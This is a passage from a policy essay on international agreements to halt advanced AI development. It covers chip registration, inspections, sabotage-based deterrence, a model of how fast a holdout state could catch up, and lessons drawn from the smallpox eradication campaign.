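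The strictest American proposal is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many fields, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass Congress and notes that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

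The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. A company's refusal is easier to overcome than a state's, because the company's government can compel it to comply. Google did not sign the Paris Call, but it would still have to obey an American law. Companies matter as holdouts mainly because they can lobby their governments or move abroad.

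### What the proposals would do about outsiders

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most detailed terms for countries that stay out. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run their agreement. Member countries could buy AI chips and use them in monitored data centres. By default, members would refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members, which would give countries a reason to join. Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet, but members could withdraw that access too.

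Each member would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s. If the council suspected a hidden site, it could order a challenge inspection, and the host government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The two countries would also use their own intelligence services to watch each other, but satellite images of a building can't replace an inspection inside it.

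These inspection rules bind only members. Members would first respond to an outsider with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions: sabotaging the project's computers, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but the country under attack would not be bound by that promise.

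Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They rely on fear of sabotage instead. They argue that if one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack power and cooling systems with malware, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked.

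The threat of sabotage can deter a holdout that has signed nothing, and it gives a state a reason to accept inspections that could show its data centres are harmless. But rivals must notice a dangerous project in time and be willing to attack it. A giant data centre is hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. If a few hundred chips are eventually enough for such a project, deterrence will be much weaker.

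In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement among NATO's members and China in which nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up and began building a data centre, a member could announce its withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest recent frontier data centre took about that long to build. A holdout could therefore break up the agreement without finishing a dangerous model.

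### Gaining consent from governments with something to lose

WHO won Ethiopia's consent by offering a programme that cost the government little. No government in the Horn wanted to keep smallpox. In a halt to dangerous AI development, however, the United States and China would have to give up a possible source of wealth and military power, and a country that stopped alone could fall behind its rival.

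Somalia's agreement to the 1977 search may be a more useful example. Its representative accepted the search in a private meeting, as part of a joint effort with three neighbours that singled out no country. An AI agreement could likewise open American and Chinese data centres to inspectors on the same day and under the same rules.

Barnett warns that a prolonged war between the leading powers could make an agreement impossible, because each side would want better AI to win the war. Ethiopian and Somali health officials met two months after the invasion of the Ogaden, but this is weak evidence that enemies would cooperate on AI, because smallpox could not help either army.

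### Checking a report that there is nothing to find

Somalia's reports that it had no smallpox lost credibility when Kenya found a patient whose infection nobody could explain. Inspectors could check a country's AI chips in a similar way. If the country has bought 100,000 and can show only 90,000, inspectors know that the other 10,000 are somewhere else, even if the government denies it.

The count would have to be extremely accurate. Missing 1% of the world's AI chips would leave the equivalent of 171,000 H100s unaccounted for, enough for another training run the size of Grok 4's.

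Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be very hard to find. A smallpox outbreak that did not die out usually grew until somebody noticed it, but a hidden data centre can stay the same size for years.

Insiders may be the best source of information about small projects. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They also consider cash rewards, like those given to informants in Somalia, but worry that governments would see these as paying citizens to betray their country. Some engineers might report a project without payment. Cappelletti names employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who publicly support the Sanders–Casar bill. But they live in a country where they can say so, and an engineer in a secret military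 laboratory would risk much more by speaking out.

WHO's adviser in Mogadishu knew about the hidden epidemic and kept quiet. Inspectors who spend years at one data centre could also come to depend on their hosts, so an agreement should require them to rotate between sites and let them report to more than one authority.

### Paying a state to stop hiding

Somali officials had little to gain from hiding smallpox once an emergency declaration brought them aid, because the disease was of no use to them. A state with a secret AI project, by contrast, expects to benefit from the project itself.

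Suppose the project is worth G to the state if nobody finds it, the chance of discovery is d, and the penalty for discovery is L. Hiding is then worth (1 − d)G − dL on average. If G is $100 billion, the chance of discovery is 20% and there is no penalty, others would have to offer more than $80 billion to make disclosure attractive. If the chance is 80% and the penalty is $50 billion, hiding loses $20 billion on average, so no payment is necessary.

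Payment could therefore sway a government that is undecided, but it cannot replace detection and penalties. Leaders may refuse any sum if they expect superintelligence to give them lasting dominance, but they would have little reason to build it if they expect it to kill them too.

Buying out secret projects would also encourage governments to start them. Giving every member something useful from the beginning would be safer. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips for countries that have few, according to Xinhua. An agreement could reserve such pools for permitted uses and offer them to countries that accept inspection.

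Somalia also asked searchers not to document cases from before the search began, which spared officials embarrassment. The 120 days for registering chips could work in the same way if governments could declare a secret cluster without admitting that they had hidden it. An amnesty should protect them from punishment but still require them to give inspectors the records of what had run there. Inspectors would need those records because a model trained two years ago can still be copied and used, whereas a smallpox patient who had recovered could not infect anyone.

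### Acting in contested territory

Taiwan is the contested territory that matters most to an AI agreement, because one of its companies makes almost all of the leading chips and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. Copying this arrangement would not require settling Taiwan's status first, just as the Guinea worm ceasefire in Sudan did not require either side to recognise the other's territorial claims.

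Members could stop shipments of chips to places held by militias without sending anyone in. But if inspectors had to enter, they would find it harder to win trust than the smallpox staff did. The guerrillas in the Ogaden eventually admitted WHO's epidemiologists. Under the draft agreement, however, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so any group hostile to either would have good reason to treat its inspectors as spies.

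### Proving absence

WHO could eventually stop searching for smallpox, but AI inspectors would have to keep searching because a closed project can start again. They could only establish that they had found no forbidden work so far.

WHO tested its searchers by checking whether they found chickenpox, and a similar test would still help. The parties to an AI agreement could hide ten small, harmless computing clusters in different countries and count how many the inspectors found. If the inspectors found only three, their failure to find violations would be weak evidence that there were none.

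The smallpox campaign also kept officials off most commissions that judged their own countries. The draft agreement instead gives the United States and China a veto over inspections of themselves. Letting experts from other countries order those inspections would make a finding of compliance much more convincing.

### Does one holdout make a halt pointless?

The argument that it does has four premises and a conclusion:

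1. At least one state that can build advanced AI will stay out of a halt or cheat.
2. It will keep making progress after the others stop.
3. It will build a dangerous system before the others can prevent it or learn to make such systems safe.
4. A dangerous system built anywhere endangers everybody.
5. Everyone else therefore gains nothing by stopping.

The first premise is plausible. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. They estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

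The second premise overlooks how much a follower learns from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an equation for this:

Follower's monthly progress = a · e^(γt) · 10^B + δ · (F − B)

F is the leader's capability and B is the follower's, both on a scale where 0 is AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as it adds chips and as its AI improves. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, which shrinks as the gap closes.

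In Gan's example the follower starts six months behind and owes 81% of its initial progress to the leader. If the leader stops at 0, the follower takes 12 months to draw level. Applying the equation to other cases, and continuing until the follower reaches 1, gives the following times:

| Follower's situation | Months to draw level | Months to outperform all scientists |
|---|---|---|
| As many chips as the leader, both research capacities growing | 4 | 20 |
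| Weaker, but adding chips (Gan's example) | 12 | 48 |
| Weaker and adding chips, but learning nothing from the leader | 20 | 49 |
| Weaker, with no new chips | 15 | about 260 |

The last figure is not a forecast, because the inputs come from a scenario rather than measurements, and the equation ignores stolen models and sudden discoveries that need few chips. But the comparison suggests that keeping the leader's methods secret would delay when the follower catches up and make almost no difference afterwards, and that cutting off new chips would do far more to limit what the follower can build next.

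The third premise depends on how advanced AI is when the leaders stop. A follower has a long way to go alone if they stop early, but may only need to catch up if they stop just short of a dangerous level. The premise also depends on how the leaders use the delay. They could press the holdout, or do safety research and share the results. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%, though a holdout would benefit only if it used the findings.

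The delay shrinks if everyone keeps accumulating chips. After a two-year pause, Gan's follower could secretly resume and catch up in less than six months. Gan estimates that after about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter this would cost more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to 32 months. Both periods are well short of the five-year pause proposed in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Scher and colleagues would let the council limit chip production, which would address the accumulation directly.

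The fourth premise is strongest for superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It is weaker for a model that is only good at hacking, because if such a model arrived two years late, many of the flaws it could exploit might already have been fixed.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. If five developers each take an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes one is 41%. If four of them stop, the chance falls to 10%. Real developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes, so the benefit of four stopping would probably be smaller.

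A partial halt could also make matters worse by putting the most careless developer in the lead. Gan finds that some domestic safety rules raise the worldwide risk because they slow the leader late in the process, which lets the follower catch up when AI is very advanced. A halt is therefore most useful if it starts early, covers the leading countries and comes with controls on chips. A cautious country that stops alone at the last moment might achieve little.

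This still does not show that a treaty is the best response. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long argument that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but a much less full argument that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must adopt one now.

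### Attacks on weak states and the power of strong ones

The power to bomb data centres would be easiest to use against countries that could not hit back, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The most likely AI holdouts have nuclear weapons or have allies that do, and attacking them could start a nuclear war.

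Protective Actions would also be open to abuse. The draft bases them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The attacker would judge its own evidence, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed. The council would review the action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments will use force anyway if they believe their survival is at stake, so it is better to agree on limits beforehand. That is a reasonable argument for having rules, but it doesn't justify leaving the judgment to the attacker. A large data centre takes months to build, so outside experts would usually have time to examine the evidence before anyone attacked.

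The agreement could also entrench the two leading powers. The United States and China could amend it without the other members' votes, and those members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestrained race would concentrate power far more, perhaps leaving ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence. Even if they are right, a halt does not require this voting rule.

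Smaller countries want more than protection from the risks. At the Barbados summit, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A halt could not allow that for the most advanced systems. It could still give smaller countries a share of the permitted computing power and a vote on changes to the rules, but the United States and China would have to give up some control, and they may refuse.
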